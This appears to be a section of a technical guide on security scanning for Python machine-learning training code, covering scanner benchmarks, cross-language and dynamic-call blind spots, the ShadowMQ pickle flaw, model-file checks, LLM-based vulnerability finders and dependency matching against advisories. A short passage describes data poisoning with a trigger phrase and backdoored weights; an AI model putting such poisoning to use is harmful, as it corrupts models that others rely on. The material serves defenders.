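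### The ICSE 2026 benchmark

Liu, Wang and colleagues chose eight of 117 scanners and tested them on two sets of programs for *An Empirical Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Python*, which they presented in April 2026 at ICSE, a major software engineering conference. A language model wrote the 120 programs in the first set, each with one planted vulnerability, and every program has a hand-repaired copy. The second set contains 108 CVEs from 62 popular open-source projects, with the fixed code where it existed.

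Both sets cover the same six types of weakness. Four appeared in the previous sections: command injection, code injection, path traversal and unsafe deserialization. The other two are SQL injection, which inserts an attacker's commands into a database query, and cross-site scripting, which inserts an attacker's script into a web page that other people open. A scanner scores a hit if it reports the right type of weakness in the right function. Reporting the weakness in the fixed version counts as a false positive.

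In *PyFlow*, Yao, Gu and Yan (2026) tested their own scanner on the benchmark and published figures for all nine tools. The first two columns of numbers below are for the real projects.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Recall on synthetic programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyFlow | 71.2% | 48.1% | 85.8% |
| Semgrep | 65.7% | 40.7% | 65.8% |
| Bearer | 62.3% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| CodeQL | 72.3% | 31.8% | 40.8% |
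| Bandit | 60.0% | 27.8% | 40.0% |
| Dlint | 72.5% | 26.9% | 49.2% |
| DevSkim | 82.4% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Snyk | 80.0% | 11.9% | 70.5% |
| Pysa | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Semgrep found 44 of the 108 vulnerabilities (40.7%). The eight established scanners together found 66.7%, according to Liu and colleagues, so running a second or third scanner is worthwhile. A team that ran all eight would still have missed 36.

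Good results on small programs don't predict good results on real ones. Snyk found 70.5% of the planted vulnerabilities but only 11.9% of the real ones. Part of that drop may have a technical cause. No whole number out of 108 gives 11.9%, which suggests that Snyk did not complete every project. Pysa, Meta's taint analyser, relies on descriptions of where untrusted data enters and where it must not go, and its standard descriptions matched almost nothing in either set.

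Bandit's figures work out to about 30 hits and 20 false positives, but it normally produces far more than 50 findings on a single large project, so the benchmark evidently counts only alerts of the right type at the known location. Its precision figures therefore measure whether a scanner stops raising the alert once the developers have fixed the problem, not what share of an ordinary report is false alarms.

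PyFlow traces data across function calls more thoroughly than the other tools, and it found eight more vulnerabilities than Semgrep. But it is a research tool, and its developers ran this test. They gave it ten minutes for each of the 206 program versions, and it ran out of time on 45. They counted those as finding nothing, so PyFlow's recall might rise with a longer time limit. The other scanners ran with default settings and in versions that are now old, such as Bandit 1.8.0.

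### Why PyVul gives much lower figures

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerabilities in Python Packages and Their Detection*, by Quan, Wang and colleagues, presents PyVul, a collection of 1,157 vulnerabilities in Python packages. To test scanners, they took the cases that involve only Python code and kept the six most frequent types of weakness, which left 244 vulnerabilities.

| Type of weakness | Vulnerabilities | Found by CodeQL | Found by Bandit |
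|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 73 | 5 | 8 |
| Path traversal | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| Resource exhaustion | 37 | 2 | 0 |
| Race conditions | 32 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SQL injection | 29 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 23 | 0 | Not tested |

Quan and colleagues tested each scanner only on the vulnerability types it claims to cover. CodeQL found 23 of 212 vulnerabilities (10.8%) and Bandit found 10 of 189 (5.3%). Pysa finished only 54 of its scans within the one-hour limit and found nothing.

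On the ICSE benchmark, the same two scanners found 31.8% and 27.8% of the vulnerabilities. The choice of weaknesses explains only part of the gap between the two benchmarks. PyVul covers six types, including three that the ICSE benchmark leaves out, and CodeQL found almost none of those. On the three types that both benchmarks share, CodeQL still found only 21 of the 152 vulnerabilities of these types in PyVul (14%), and Bandit found 7%.

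The vulnerability types that only the ICSE benchmark includes probably matter more. Command injection, code injection and unsafe deserialization usually end in a recognizable call, such as `subprocess.run`, `eval` or `pickle.load`, which a scanner can match without analyzing the rest of the program. Cross-site scripting has no such marker, and in the cases that Quan and colleagues examined, developers had fixed it in database code, server responses, browser JavaScript and server settings.

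The kind of software also differs. PyVul consists of packages, many of which are libraries that never receive web requests themselves. Their untrusted input arrives through function parameters, when another program passes on what a user typed. CodeQL's standard list of untrusted sources can't include every parameter of every library.

Scanners often miss a weakness because they have no suitable rule for it, even when it is a type they nominally cover. Quan and colleagues attribute 52.5% of CodeQL's misses and 40.7% of Bandit's to this. For example, CodeQL's rule for request forgery checks whether a project has switched off its framework's protection. In the real cases, the protection was usually on, but the developers had left particular pages uncovered.

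The two studies also count detections differently. For PyVul, two researchers read every alert of the right type and judged whether it described the actual vulnerability. The ICSE benchmark counts any alert of the right type in the right function, so a scanner can get credit for a coincidental match.

PyVul also shows how many warnings reviewers may have to read after a scan. Bandit produced 323,023 warnings, about 1,700 per project, which included ten of the vulnerabilities. CodeQL averaged about 29 warnings per project.

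For a short script like `train.py`, recall is probably higher than either benchmark suggests, because the dangerous lines are direct calls to well-known functions and each has a matching rule, as described in the previous section. A large training codebase with helper modules, settings files and its own compiled extensions is harder to scan.

### An early test on machine-learning libraries

Much of what runs in a training job is C++ code inside the libraries. *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested five C and C++ scanners on 410 known bugs: 245 in TensorFlow, 60 in MXNet, 58 in PyTorch and 47 in Mlpack. The scanners were Flawfinder, RATS, Cppcheck, Infer and the Clang static analyzer. Together they found six of the bugs, or 1.5%, which the abstract misprints as 0.01%. The published version, *Automatic Static Vulnerability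 Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, gives the total as five but lists hits in six different files.

At least one of the six looks like luck. TensorFlow's developers had fixed a crash by raising a thread's memory setting from 2048 to 8192. Flawfinder flagged that line because it calls a function named `StrCat`, which is also the name of an old Windows function that can write past the end of a buffer. TensorFlow's `StrCat` is a different function that builds a new string, and the warning was unrelated to the thread's memory.

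The study's main example is a buffer overflow, which means that a program writes outside the memory it has reserved. TensorFlow keeps data in tensors, and part of its code copies a tensor's dimensions into a list before handing the result back to Python. In simplified form, the old and new code looked like this:

```cpp
// Before the fix
InlinedVector<npy_intp, 4> dims(ndims);  // a list with ndims entries
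dims[0] = TF_TensorByteSize(tensor);     // overwrites the first entry

// After the fix
InlinedVector<npy_intp, 4> dims(ndims);
CHECK_EQ(ndims, 0);                      // stops unless ndims is zero
dims.push_back(TF_TensorByteSize(tensor));  // adds a new entry
```

The variable `ndims` is the number of dimensions. A scalar tensor has none, so its list is empty. The old code still writes to the list's first entry, which is out of bounds. The new code checks the number of dimensions and then adds an entry, which grows the list before storing the value.

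According to Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, to catch this a scanner would have to understand `CHECK_EQ`, a TensorFlow shorthand that isn't part of C++, and trace `ndims` back to the Python call where a user chose the tensor. None of the five scanners could do either. Flawfinder and RATS only search for the names of risky functions, and the faulty line contains none.

The study is mainly of historical interest. It counts any kind of defect, including slow code, as a "vulnerability", so its 410 bugs are a much broader group than CVEs. It ran the scanners only on the files that each fix had changed, which puts any tool that traces data between files at a disadvantage. Flawfinder and RATS were already no longer in active development at the time. The result does not show how a current version of CodeQL would do on the same bugs, but scanners still face the obstacle in the TensorFlow example,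 where a value starts in Python and causes harm in C++.

### Calls that the code does not name

A Python program can decide while running which function to call. This code loads a checkpoint, but the name `torch.load` does not appear in it:

```python
load = getattr(torch, cfg["loader"])
state = load(cfg["checkpoint"])
```

If the settings file contains `loader: load`, the second line does what `torch.load` does. Bandit's rule B614 looks for a call with that name, so it doesn't match this line.

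Data-flow scanners have the same difficulty on a larger scale. To follow data between functions, they must determine which function each call runs, which is hard in Python because a variable can hold any function or object. PyFlow tries four methods in turn, the last of which is to look for functions with a matching name. The matches can include functions that the program would never call at that point, which can lead a scanner to report flows that can't happen. If a scanner leaves out functions that the program does call, it misses real flows. Yao and colleagues traced PyFlow's 17 misses on the synthetic programs to attribute names that the program builds while running and to library functions for which the tool lacked adequate descriptions.

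Research code often goes further and names whole classes in its settings, so that someone can switch datasets or models without editing Python:

```yaml
dataset:
  class: lab.data.CachedFeatures
  args: {path: data/features.npy}
```

```python
spec = cfg["dataset"]
module, name = spec["class"].rsplit(".", 1)
cls = getattr(importlib.import_module(module), name)
dataset = cls(**spec["args"])
```

If `CachedFeatures` opens its file with `np.load` and `allow_pickle=True`, a pattern scanner would still flag that line in the class definition. A data-flow scanner can't connect the line to the settings, because the only link is a string in a YAML file. The tracing tool in the 2026 model-hub study had the same problem with imports that model code chooses at run time.

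This style also creates a vulnerability. Anyone who can edit the file can write `class: os.system` with `args: {command: ...}`, and the program will run that shell command when it tries to create the dataset. No dangerous function appears in the source code. The usual fix is to list the permitted classes in a dictionary, such as `DATASETS = {"cached": CachedFeatures}`, and look the name up there. An attacker can then name only those classes, and a scanner can at least find them in the code.

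### Input that arrives as data

A taint rule works only if it knows where untrusted data enters and which operations are dangerous. In training code it may know neither. This loop converts a downloaded collection of papers into text:

```python
for line in open("downloaded/papers.jsonl"):
    row = json.loads(line)
    text = pymupdf4llm.to_markdown(row["pdf"])
```

Each row names a PDF file. The dataset's publisher could carry out a path traversal attack through the dataset, rather than through a web request, by putting the path of a private document in one row. The document's contents would then end up in the training data.

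A scanner that trusts local files will not treat `row` as untrusted, and it may also fail to recognize what the function does. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) describes a real web application in which a path supplied by a user reached `to_markdown`. Neither CodeQL nor Bandit recognized that this function reads a file, although people install its library millions of times a month. A team can add the function to its own rules, but training projects use many small libraries, each with similar functions.

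Scanners can also miss data flows that pass through storage. Of the 30 cross-site scripting cases that Quan and colleagues examined closely, 16 were stored, meaning that the application saves a user's text to a database and later shows it to someone else. Neither CodeQL nor Pysa connects the saving to the later reading. Checkpoints follow the same route when one script downloads a file to a shared disk and another script, perhaps written by a different person, loads it later. The danger comes from the download and the load together, but only the file path links the two scripts.

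### Calls from Python into compiled code

Training programs pass most of their heavy work to compiled code, and teams often write small extensions themselves to speed up one operation. In Python, the call looks harmless:

```python
rows = fast_ops.gather(table, index)  # index comes from the dataset
```

The matching C++ or CUDA code might contain this line:

```cpp
out[i] = table[index[i]];  // nothing checks the size of index[i]
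```

If the dataset contains an index past the end of the table, the program reads memory that belongs to something else. A Python scanner stops at `fast_ops` because a compiled module has no Python source to examine. A C++ scanner can read the second line but can't determine who chose the index. To report the flaw with confidence, a tool would have to follow the data across both languages, and neither CodeQL nor Pysa does that. When PyFlow lacks the body of a function, it treats the data as passing through unchanged. This keeps the trace going but can't reveal a mistake inside the function.

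The programme of the same ICSE conference includes PyXray, a method for tracing calls across languages. Until scanners adopt something like it, a team with its own extensions should scan the code in each language separately and have a person review the code where the languages meet. The reviewer should look for simple checks, such as tests of every tensor's shape, number type and index range before the code uses it.

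### ShadowMQ: a flaw that both kinds of scanner can miss

Several of these causes combined in ShadowMQ, a group of vulnerabilities named by the security company Oligo Security. They affected inference servers, which run finished models and answer requests. Many training stacks install the same software, for instance to generate text that a model then trains on.

The servers split their work over several processes, which exchange messages through a library named ZeroMQ. Its Python version offers a convenient way to receive a Python object:

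```python
task = socket.recv_pyobj()
```

Inside the library, this function passes the raw message it receives to `pickle.loads`. The servers accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could send a message to that socket could run code on the machine.

A scanner rule that looks for `pickle.loads` does not match the line above, because the call to pickle is in the library's code, not the server's. The function's name gives only a hint of this. Trail of Bits found the same gap with pandas and NumPy. The solution in both cases is to read the library and write a rule for the wrapper. In Semgrep, the pattern `$SOCKET.recv_pyobj(...)` is enough.

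Oligo first found the problem in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models. Meta replaced pickle with JSON that October. The researchers then found nearly the same code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. In several cases, developers had copied whole files from another project. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server had borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang.

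vLLM moved its users to a new engine that does not have the flaw. NVIDIA added a check that each message carries a valid cryptographic signature, and Modular switched to a safer message format. According to Oligo, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable.

SCA does poorly here for two reasons. First, an inventory lists the ZeroMQ package, but the CVEs are assigned to the servers that exposed the function, because the function itself works as its designers intended. Second, projects copy code from each other. An advisory for vLLM names the package `vllm` and a range of versions, so it can't match SGLang, which contains the same code under a different package name. SCA reports copied code only once the project containing it has its own advisory, and some of the affected projects had none.

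A team can look for such cases in its own environment with a plain text search of the installed packages:

```bash
grep -rnE "recv_pyobj|[Aa]dapted from" \
  "$(python3 -c 'import site; print(site.getsitepackages()[0])')"
```

Most of the "adapted from" comments will be harmless credits, but when a new advisory appears, they show which other packages may contain the same code.

Oligo also reports thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet. The researchers searched for the greeting that every ZeroMQ socket sends, so the count may include programs that don't use pickle. Oligo also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells a product that detects this kind of attack. The flaws themselves are not in doubt, since Meta, NVIDIA, vLLM and Modular all changed their software.

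### Why weight files need their own scanner

A code scanner can flag the `torch.load` line in `train.py`, but it can't tell whether `checkpoints/last.pt` is malicious. The file contains no source code for SAST to parse and no package name or version for SCA to look up.

Model-file scanners do this job. They read the instructions in a pickle file without carrying them out, list the functions that the file would import, and compare them with a list of known dangerous or known safe ones. Python's own tools can show the raw material. A PyTorch checkpoint is normally a zip archive with a pickle file inside:

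```bash
unzip -p checkpoints/last.pt '*/data.pkl' > /tmp/data.pkl
python3 -m pickletools /tmp/data.pkl | grep GLOBAL
```

For an ordinary set of weights, the output lists functions such as `torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2`, which rebuilds a tensor. If it lists `posix system`, loading the file would run a shell command, because that is how Python's `os.system` appears in a pickle file on Linux. This check does not replace a proper scanner. For example, it would miss function names in newer versions of the pickle format, which store them on separate lines.

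Researchers have repeatedly found ways to get malicious files past model-file scanners. A clean result therefore makes it less likely that a file is malicious, but doesn't remove the need for `weights_only=True` or the safetensors format. The scan should run after the download and before anything loads the file, and should record the file's hash so that a later job can confirm it has the same file.

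### What no code scanner addresses

Some attacks on a training job, such as data poisoning, involve no faulty code. Someone who contributes to a public dataset could add a few hundred examples in which a certain phrase always comes with the wrong label. The training script would read them correctly, and the model would learn to make that mistake whenever the phrase appears. The scanners in this section would not prevent this even if they found every flaw in the code.

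Downloaded weights can have the same problem. A safetensors file holds only numbers, so it can't run commands, but the numbers may still encode behaviour that someone trained into the model on purpose. Detecting this requires testing the model or knowing who made it.

Code scanners also have no information about the environment the code runs in, such as who can write to the checkpoint folder or which machines can reach the training network.

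### Language models as vulnerability finders

Language models can avoid some of these limits. A model doesn't need a rule for `to_markdown`, because it can infer from the name and documentation that the function reads a file. It has more trouble recognizing when code is safe.

Quan and colleagues tested vulnerability detection on 300 functions from PyVul, half of them vulnerable. When the safe half consisted of unrelated functions, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on similar examples found 81.3% of the vulnerable functions, with a precision of 63.9%. In a harder test, the safe half consisted of the same vulnerable functions after their developers had fixed them. The model labelled every function safe after training on 300 examples, and nearly every function vulnerable after training on 1,500. It was right half the time in both cases, no better than chance.

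A fix often changes only a line or two. It may also consist of a call to a new checking function, whose code is unavailable to a model that receives one function at a time.

Those were old models, but a system built on a newer one had the same weakness. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) describes a system with four reviewers, for security, correctness, performance and style. The first three can call Claude Opus 4.5, while the style reviewer only matches fixed patterns. In its main setting, the system flags a function if the security or correctness reviewer flags it. On 202 Python functions from PyVul, 100 vulnerable and 102 fixed, it flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable ones and about 85% of the fixed ones.

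Rajan argues that this trade-off suits a security audit because missing a vulnerability is worse than wasting a review. But flagging every function in this test would have given 100% recall and 49.5% precision, both higher than MultiVer's 82.7% and 48.8%. MultiVer's other settings changed the number of alerts but were not much better at separating vulnerable code from fixed code. Rajan also compares MultiVer's recall with the 81.3% of the trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that figure comes from the easier test with unrelated functions.

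Ordinary scanners flag fixed code too. Semgrep's figures on the ICSE benchmark correspond to alerts on 44 of 108 vulnerable versions and 23 of 98 fixed ones. Semgrep missed far more vulnerabilities than MultiVer did, but its alerts at least made it more likely that the code was vulnerable. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because Semgrep searched whole projects while MultiVer received the relevant functions one by one.

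The weakness doesn't seem to be inherent in language models. Wang, Xu and Asokan built a tool in which a conventional program analyser follows the code step by step from its entry points. At each step, the tool prompts a language model with a short question about what a value means, such as whether it is a file path that came from a user. On a set of known Python vulnerabilities and their fixes, 87% of the tool's alerts were correct, as were 88% of its verdicts overall. Results were similar on CVEs that appeared after the model's training ended, so the model is unlikely to have simply memorized the answers.

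They also ran the tool on 103 open-source projects and found 15 probable new vulnerabilities, nine of which the developers confirmed. The largest project took about fourteen hours and cost an estimated $3.19 in model use. The tool looks for common flaws in web applications, so it would need new policies to treat checkpoints and datasets as untrusted.

Most teams are more likely to use a general coding agent, which can open files, search a project and follow function calls. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with five specialized language-model tools and four conventional scanners, including CodeQL and Semgrep. The agents had the highest recall on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. Both kinds of tool missed vulnerabilities because they lacked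 information about a project's own functions, as with `CHECK_EQ`, and results improved substantially when the researchers supplied accurate descriptions of those functions.

The researchers then ran the tools on 24 active projects and judged a sample of 6,442 warnings. About 92% were false alarms, though the rate varied widely between tools. The lowest was 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java. The most common mistake was to misjudge what a line does, for example by treating a harmless operation as dangerous. Codex helped label the warnings, including those from its own scans. The researchers checked samples by hand, but the labels could still be somewhat biased.

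Cost and scan time varied just as widely. The most expensive scan of a single project cost $1,247.66 and the slowest took more than three days, both with older models. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the recall figures probably understate what an agent can find at the end of 2026. Li and colleagues did not test Python, and their results don't show how often a current agent would flag a training script that someone has already repaired.

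A team can check that for itself by giving the agent the original `train.py` and then, in a fresh session, a copy with safe YAML loading, `weights_only=True` and the other repairs from the previous section. If the agent reports the same problems in both, its alerts are of little use unless a person reads every one. A later section covers a separate use of language models, judging the findings of an ordinary scanner.

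## Listing Python dependencies and matching them to known vulnerabilities

An SCA scan can miss a vulnerable package without showing an error message. This can happen if the package is missing from the scan's list, or if the advisory for it gives the wrong package name or the wrong versions.

### Three lists for one project

A scanner can take its list from the declared requirements, a lock file or the installed environment. These commands produce all three for the example project:

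```bash
# Declared requirements
cat requirements.txt

# Lock file: the versions an installer would choose today
uv pip compile requirements.txt --python-version 3.10 \
  --python-platform x86_64-manylinux_2_28 -o requirements.lock

# Installed environment
docker build -t example-train .
docker run --rm --entrypoint pip3 example-train freeze --all > installed.txt
```

`requirements.txt` holds the declared requirements, which are the four packages that someone chose and typed in.

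The second command uses uv, a Python package installer, to write a lock file. uv starts with the four packages, adds the packages they require, then adds the packages those require, and continues until there are none left to add. If several packages require the same one, uv looks for a version they all accept and normally takes the newest. Transformers 4.46.3, for example, accepts NumPy 1.17 or later, while `torch` 2.5.1 requires exactly SymPy 1.13.1, an algebra library. The lock file for the example lists roughly fifty packages, each with an exact version.

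The platform option is easy to forget, but it affects which packages a lock file includes. On an ordinary Linux server, `torch` 2.5.1 requires a dozen NVIDIA packages and Triton, which compiles code for GPUs. It requires none of them on a Mac, so a lock file made there without the option leaves them all out.

The third command lists the packages pip finds inside the finished image. Installing a wheel creates a folder whose name ends in `.dist-info`, which contains a file with the package's name and version. The list also includes `pip`, `setuptools` and `wheel`, which came with Ubuntu's `python3-pip` package.

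| Package | Declared | Lock file | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ray` | 2.9.1 | 2.9.1 | 2.9.1 |
| `numpy` | Missing | Newest compatible version today | Newest compatible version on the build date |
| `nvidia-cudnn-cu12` | Missing | 9.1.0.70 | 9.1.0.70 |
| `setuptools` | Missing | Missing | Ubuntu's copy |

The installed environment is the best evidence of what a job ran. In the example, it can change between builds without anyone editing a file, because the `Dockerfile` installs from `requirements.txt`, which pins only four versions. If the `Dockerfile` installed from the lock file instead, the last two columns would match except for Ubuntu's own tools, and any other difference would be worth investigating.

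Two scanners can report very different numbers of vulnerabilities for the same requirements file. Pip-audit, a free scanner for Python packages, works out the full set of dependencies before checking them, while a simpler scanner checks only the packages named in the file.

### What makes the list wrong

A requirement such as `transformers>=4.40` names a package but doesn't specify an exact version to check for vulnerabilities. Some scanners skip the requirement, and others assume a version. Either way, the result may not reflect the version that a training job used.

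Notebooks cause a different problem. A cell containing `!pip install` or `%pip install` adds a package to whatever environment the notebook runs in, and no requirements file mentions it. After the conversion described earlier, a text search finds these cells:

```bash
grep -rnE "get_ipython\(\).*pip.*install" --include='*_nb.py' .
```

The search gives the package's name but often no version. Hosted notebook services may delete the environment at the end of a session, so it helps to run `pip freeze` in the last cell and save the output with the results.

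People also install packages straight from a Git repository, usually to get a feature before its release. The version number then comes from the source code, so a development copy of Transformers might have the version `4.47.0.dev0`, which Python's rules place before 4.47.0. A scanner will therefore report every flaw fixed in 4.47.0, even if this copy already contains the fix. Version numbers are even less reliable for forks, because someone can change the code without changing the number. The commit is a better identifier, and `pip freeze` prints it for Git installs. Some advisories can be matched to it. For example, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gives a range of commits as well as version numbers.

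Conda, an installer popular in scientific computing, has its own package index, where some packages have different names than on PyPI. PyTorch, for example, is `pytorch` on conda and `torch` on PyPI. Most Python packages from conda leave a `.dist-info` folder, so ordinary scanners detect them. Other software from conda, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, is recorded only in the environment's `conda-meta` folder. Scanners that don't read this folder miss such software, and those that do can't match it to advisories for PyPI packages.

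PyTorch's own download site adds the CUDA version to the version number, as in `2.5.1+cu124`. PyPI has no release with that label. By default, pip-audit looks up each package and version on PyPI, so it lists this one as skipped. The notice is easy to overlook in an otherwise clean report. Removing the label before the scan solves the problem:

```bash
sed -E 's/\+cu[0-9]+//' installed.txt > to-scan.txt
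pip-audit --no-deps --disable-pip -r to-scan.txt
```

The two options tell pip-audit to check the list as it stands, since it is already complete.

### From a name and a version to a finding

For each package, the scanner forms an identifier such as `pkg:pypi/ray`. The `pypi` part is necessary because another package index may have an unrelated `ray`. PyPI ignores capitalization in package names and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as equivalent, so the scanner must too.

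An advisory for that identifier gives the version that introduced the flaw and either the first fixed version or the last affected one. The installed version is affected if one of these conditions holds:

```text
introduced <= installed < fixed
introduced <= installed <= last affected
```

A scanner should match the example's Ray 2.9.1 to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-517* (2026). The advisory lists the PyPI package `ray`, with an introduced version of 0, meaning the first release onward, and a last affected version of 2.49.2. The package names match, and 2.9.1 is in the affected range because both versions start with 2 and 9 is less than 49. A scanner that compared the versions as text would miss the match, because the character 9 sorts after the character 4.

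OSV's *PYSEC-2026-519* (2026) concerns another Ray flaw, which version 2.8.1 fixed. Version 2.9.1 is later, so it is outside the affected range and a scanner does not report the flaw.

A third Ray advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2273* (2026), is closer to everyday training work. It covers versions before 2.56.0, which can run hidden code while reading WebDataset archives, a common format for large training sets. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-57516*, Ray unpickles some files in these archives and calls `torch.load` on others with `weights_only=False`. Upgrading PyTorch would not help, because Ray explicitly turns off the safer mode. The match with Ray 2.9.1 is correct, although `train.py` never reads a WebDataset archive.

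In a false match, the version falls inside the advisory's affected range but the installed copy does not have the flaw, as can happen with patched builds. OSV's *ECHO-e817-9967-6723* (2026) records that Echo, which distributes such builds, fixed CVE-2026-41486 in its Ray build `2.52.0+echo.1`. The original Ray 2.52.0 presumably lacks the fix, since Echo had to add it, so the Ray project's first fixed version must be later than 2.52.0. Python's rules place `2.52.0+echo.1` just after 2.52.0 and before 2.52.1, so a scanner that compares Echo's build with the original advisory puts it inside the affected range and reports a flaw that is no longer there.

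The opposite mistake is also possible, because Echo's record uses the identifier `pkg:pypi/ray` too. Version 2.52.1 of the ordinary package would sort after `2.52.0+echo.1`, so a scanner that applied Echo's record to it would treat it as fixed, whether or not it was. The record has a separate index name, `Echo:PyPi`, to distinguish Echo's package from the ordinary one, but this works only if the scanner checks that name.

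A PyTorch version with a CUDA label, such as `2.5.1+cu124`, sorts after 2.5.1 and before 2.6.0. It therefore matches an advisory that gives 2.6.0 as the first fixed version. If the advisory instead gives 2.5.1 as the last affected version, a scanner that only compares sort order will treat `2.5.1+cu124` as unaffected and miss the flaw.

Matching by name alone is much less reliable. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) searched three vulnerability sources for the repository names of packages related to language models. They found 7,151 records, including 2,740 duplicates. They dropped 4,231 (96%) of the remaining 4,411 because those records did not concern a package on their list. Often, the record had matched because some other software had a similar name.

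### What each database supplies

A CVE record provides an identifier and a description, but it doesn't have to name a package on PyPI. Other databases add that information.

PyPA's database covers only PyPI packages and uses their PyPI names. GitHub's database covers many package indexes and separates advisories that its staff have reviewed from those they have not. An unreviewed advisory may name no package, so a scanner can't match it to a dependency. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language-model software, 162 of them for PyPI packages. The advisories have fields for the package, versions, severity and type of weakness, but none that shows whether an attack works through a model's prompts or output, so a person has to read the description to find out.

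The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, adds severity scores and product lists to CVEs. It has its own naming scheme for products. For example, Ray 2.6.3 is `cpe:2.3:a:anyscale:ray:2.6.3`, where `anyscale` is the company that maintains Ray. A scanner that relies on the NVD must match this name to the PyPI package `ray`.

OSV, which Google runs, gathers vulnerability records from GitHub, PyPA and many other sources into one format. It keeps the original records and links those about the same flaw, so a scanner should combine linked records into a single finding.

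| Scanner | Main source for Python packages |
|---|---|
| Pip-audit | PyPA's records through PyPI, or OSV if the user selects it |
| OSV-Scanner | OSV |
| Dependabot | GitHub |
| Trivy and Grype | Mainly GitHub |
| Docker Scout | Several sources, including PyPA |
| GitLab dependency scanning | GitLab's own database |
| Snyk | Snyk's own database |
| OWASP Dependency-Check | Mainly the NVD |

Commercial databases often overlap with the public ones. For example, Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting ray package, versions [,2.56.0)* (2026) gives the WebDataset flaw its own identifier but lists the same fixed version. A second scanner is more useful if it draws on a different source, since two scanners that both use GitHub's advisories will share most of their gaps.

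### The NVD's change of April 2026

NIST previously aimed to analyse every CVE. Since 15 April 2026, it has added severity scores and product lists only to priority CVEs, such as those in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities (NIST, 2026). The rest still get an entry, but it is labelled "lowest priority" and has no date for further work. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score to CVEs that come with one.

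CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST analysed almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. It moved all backlogged CVEs from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular CVE, but only if they already know about it.

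A scanner that relies on the NVD's product lists can't match a CVE that lacks one. It gives no warning of this, so its reports may get shorter even though the software is just as vulnerable. The example's packages date from 2023 and 2024, and flaws found in them since then could easily be in the backlog.

Scanners that use PyPA's or GitHub's records can still match these CVEs, because those databases supply their own package names and version ranges. The CVEs may still lack a severity score, so a scanner set to show only high and critical findings may leave them out of its report. The loss of product lists matters more for software outside PyPI, such as compiled libraries, because fewer databases offer an alternative.

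### Dependencies in 52 language-model repositories

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) checked the GitHub repositories of 52 open language models for a `requirements.txt` or `setup.py` file. The paper's overview says that only 30 repositories (58%) had one, but its later vulnerability analysis counts 33. A scanner that reads only declared requirements would have nothing to check in the others.

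The files that did exist listed about 12 packages on average, while the code in a typical repository imported 39, including parts of Python's standard library.

Of the 33 repositories in the vulnerability analysis, 25 (75.8%) listed at least one vulnerable version. The researchers counted a loose requirement such as `transformers>=4.0` as vulnerable if any version in the range had a known flaw, even though an installer would normally choose a recent one, so the 75.8% figure doesn't measure how many new installations would be vulnerable. The figure for exact versions is more informative, and 19.8% of those were vulnerable, compared with 28.5% of the ranges. Transformers had the worst results, with vulnerable versions in 18 of the 22 requirements that named it. StarCoder, a model for writing code, required `transformers==4.28.1`, so anyone who followed its instructions installed a vulnerable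 version.

The study also found that half of the vulnerabilities in these repositories' packages went undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. This is the time from the first affected release to public disclosure, whether or not anyone knew about the flaw during that time. A clean scan therefore provides little evidence about unreported flaws, some of which may have been in a package for years.

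The 56.2-month figure may be too high. The researchers took vulnerability data from Snyk, whose ranges of affected versions often have no lower limit. For the WebDataset flaw, Snyk lists every version before 2.56.0. If nobody has checked when a flaw first appeared, the method dates it to the package's first release. The comparison with other Python packages is also uncertain, because a few projects dominate the sample. TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the server-management tool Ansible account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities, and a single TensorFlow release fixed 117.

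Few of the repositories showed signs of regular maintenance, and only nine of the 52 had accepted a code change that dealt with a vulnerability. Half of the changes that updated a package came within 11 days of the release of the fixed version, but the slowest took 502 days. These figures exclude repositories that never updated anything, so 11 days is not a typical response time.

Hu and colleagues mapped 13,486 packages related to language models and the dependencies between them. Over 1,300 packages depended on Transformers, directly or through others, so one flaw in Transformers could lead to findings in many projects. That count is an upper limit on the damage, because a package can depend on Transformers without using the vulnerable part.

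Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 language-model services on the public internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. More than 90% of the vulnerable services ran Ollama, Open WebUI or Dify, which are programs for running models and building applications on them. The 45.6% figure shows how slowly people install updates, but it is not an estimate of how many training jobs are vulnerable.

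### ShadowRay: a real exposure that scans did not show

Ray has a web dashboard, normally on port 8265, through which users submit jobs. Before version 2.52.0 it had no login, so anyone who could reach the port could run commands on the cluster. The security firm Bishop Fox reported this to Anyscale, and in November 2023 it became CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

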